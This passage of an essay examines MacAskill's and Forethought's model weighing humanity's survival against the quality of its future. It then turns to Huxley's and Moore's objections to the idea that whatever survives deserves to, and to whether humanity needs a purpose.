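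The figure of 36 depends heavily on the starting numbers, because the ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)]. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, gives ratios from 1.9, when *S* is 0.65 and *F* is 0.5, to 9,801, when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The ratio also assumes that each problem is solved completely, and nobody knows how to do that for either one. With MacAskill's numbers, raising *F* by one percentage point is worth only eight times as much as raising *S* by one.

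Since the two factors multiply, improving either one makes the other more important. If *F* rose from 0.1 to 0.5, each percentage point of survival would be worth five times as much.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The low value of *F* needs the most defence. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as freedom and the treatment of digital minds, and our descendants get each of them 60 per cent right, the future has 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the value of the best one.

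The scale is also unusual. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as a guarantee of the other. So we should be willing to swap a future worth 10 per cent of the best one for a one-in-ten chance of the best future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Most people would refuse that swap if the guaranteed future was a happy one.

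*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that such gambles go against common sense, since a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people already seems to have a good part of all possible value. But it argues that if value has a ceiling, how much good we can do today depends on how well things went for ancient societies or distant aliens, which seems absurd.

If value instead grows in proportion to the resources that people use, the model puts a free and happy humanity that stayed around one star in the same "near-0" category as people in a comfortable reserve, though most of us would want to tell these futures apart. The paper estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so a humanity that stayed around one star would achieve about one part in 10²² of the possible value. Forethought counts anything within 0.1 percentage points of zero as "near-0".

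Even a pandemic that killed every human being might lead to "survival" in the model. In a reply under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill stresses that the 20 per cent risk covers every way of locking in a nearly worthless future, of which extinction is only one. Forethought also thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out.

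In the model, extinction scores zero and the future is assumed to be better than that on average. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a blog post, objects that people could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for example by mistreating vast numbers of digital minds. If *F* were negative, making survival more likely would do harm. This possibility makes the quality of the future harder to ignore, though it doesn't show that survival is bad.

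The same post expresses doubt that anyone can predict how today's actions will affect the far future. A space treaty signed now might turn out worse than one written later with better advice. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that improving the future may be harder than protecting it. Forethought guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than protecting it but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that the two roughly cancel out. Guesses this rough support little more than the conclusion that both kinds of work are worth doing.

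Some critics defend survival as a practical aim. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, replies that maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, and that most lasting mistakes that matter would be existential catastrophes anyway. Another reader suggests that America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it. On the same forum, the user jackva objects that few projects clearly help with one aim and not the other. These are good reasons to work on survival, but they don't make it a good measure of how people are doing, because survival can be the right first priority without being enough for people to do well.

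### Does lasting prove anything?

There is also an old argument that whatever survives has shown that it deserved to. By this reasoning, people would have no cause for complaint if machines outlasted them.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, thought this came from misunderstanding "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions at the time. In a lecture at Oxford in 1893, he gave the example of a returning ice age, in which the fittest plants would be "more and more stunted and humbler and humbler organisms", as The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* reported the following week. He had already written in an 1890 letter, which appears in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, that natural selection may work towards degradation, and mentioned parasites that live on the skin of other animals.

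Huxley also thought that people should resist the struggle for existence. He wrote in an earlier essay, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015), that society, unlike nature, has "a definite moral object", and that a good citizen tries to limit the struggle. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that human ethics might lose a fight with the rest of nature. It might, but losing wouldn't make people wrong to resist, just as a man who drowns while trying to save a child wasn't wrong to try.

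G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that nobody can analyse goodness in non-moral terms, and he called the attempt the *naturalistic fallacy*. He counted Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", among those who had committed it. We can agree that one kind of conduct is more evolved than another and still sensibly ask whether it is better. Moore remarked that the Europeans' survival in North America, which they took as a sign of superiority, showed only that they could kill the Native Americans more easily than the Native Americans could kill them.

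Moore noticed that Spencer didn't consistently equate "better" with "more evolved". Spencer sometimes called conduct good because it brought pleasure, in which case evolution would at most be a rough guide to what is good. And being able to sensibly ask whether two things are the same doesn't show that they differ, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O.

Smallpox is a counterexample to the argument that whatever survives deserves to. It lasted for thousands of years and killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, and nobody thinks its survival until 1977 was to its credit. The argument also can't help anyone choose which outcome to bring about, because it implies that the machines deserved to win if they win, and that people deserved to win if they switch the machines off first.

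### Do these tests need humanity to have a purpose?

Living things such as head lice can exist without a purpose. People can be useful just by serving someone else's purpose. Influence matters to people because they have their own aims, but those aims can differ between people and change over time. People can have interests even without plans, as a newborn baby does when it is hungry.

Aristotle's account of living well does assume that humans have a purpose, because it derives the human good from a characteristic human activity. If living well means being happy or getting what one wants, it requires no such purpose. Frick doesn't need one either, since people can value humanity for its own sake, as they can an old forest, without thinking that it is for anything.

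Bostrom's "potential" sounds the most like a purpose, since we say that an acorn has the potential to become an oak. But a baby has the potential to become a nurse or a burglar, so potential alone doesn't show what humanity ought to become. Bostrom's definition includes the word "desirable", so someone has to judge which developments are desirable. That judgment requires a standard of value, but the standard needn't come from any purpose that humanity was given in advance.

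MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls *viatopia* rather than a specific destination. In viatopia, society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful reflection before major decisions. He adds that readers who don't believe in objective values can think instead of what they would prefer after ideal reflection. But he leaves open who should do the reflecting, and a council of wise machines might do it very well without human involvement.
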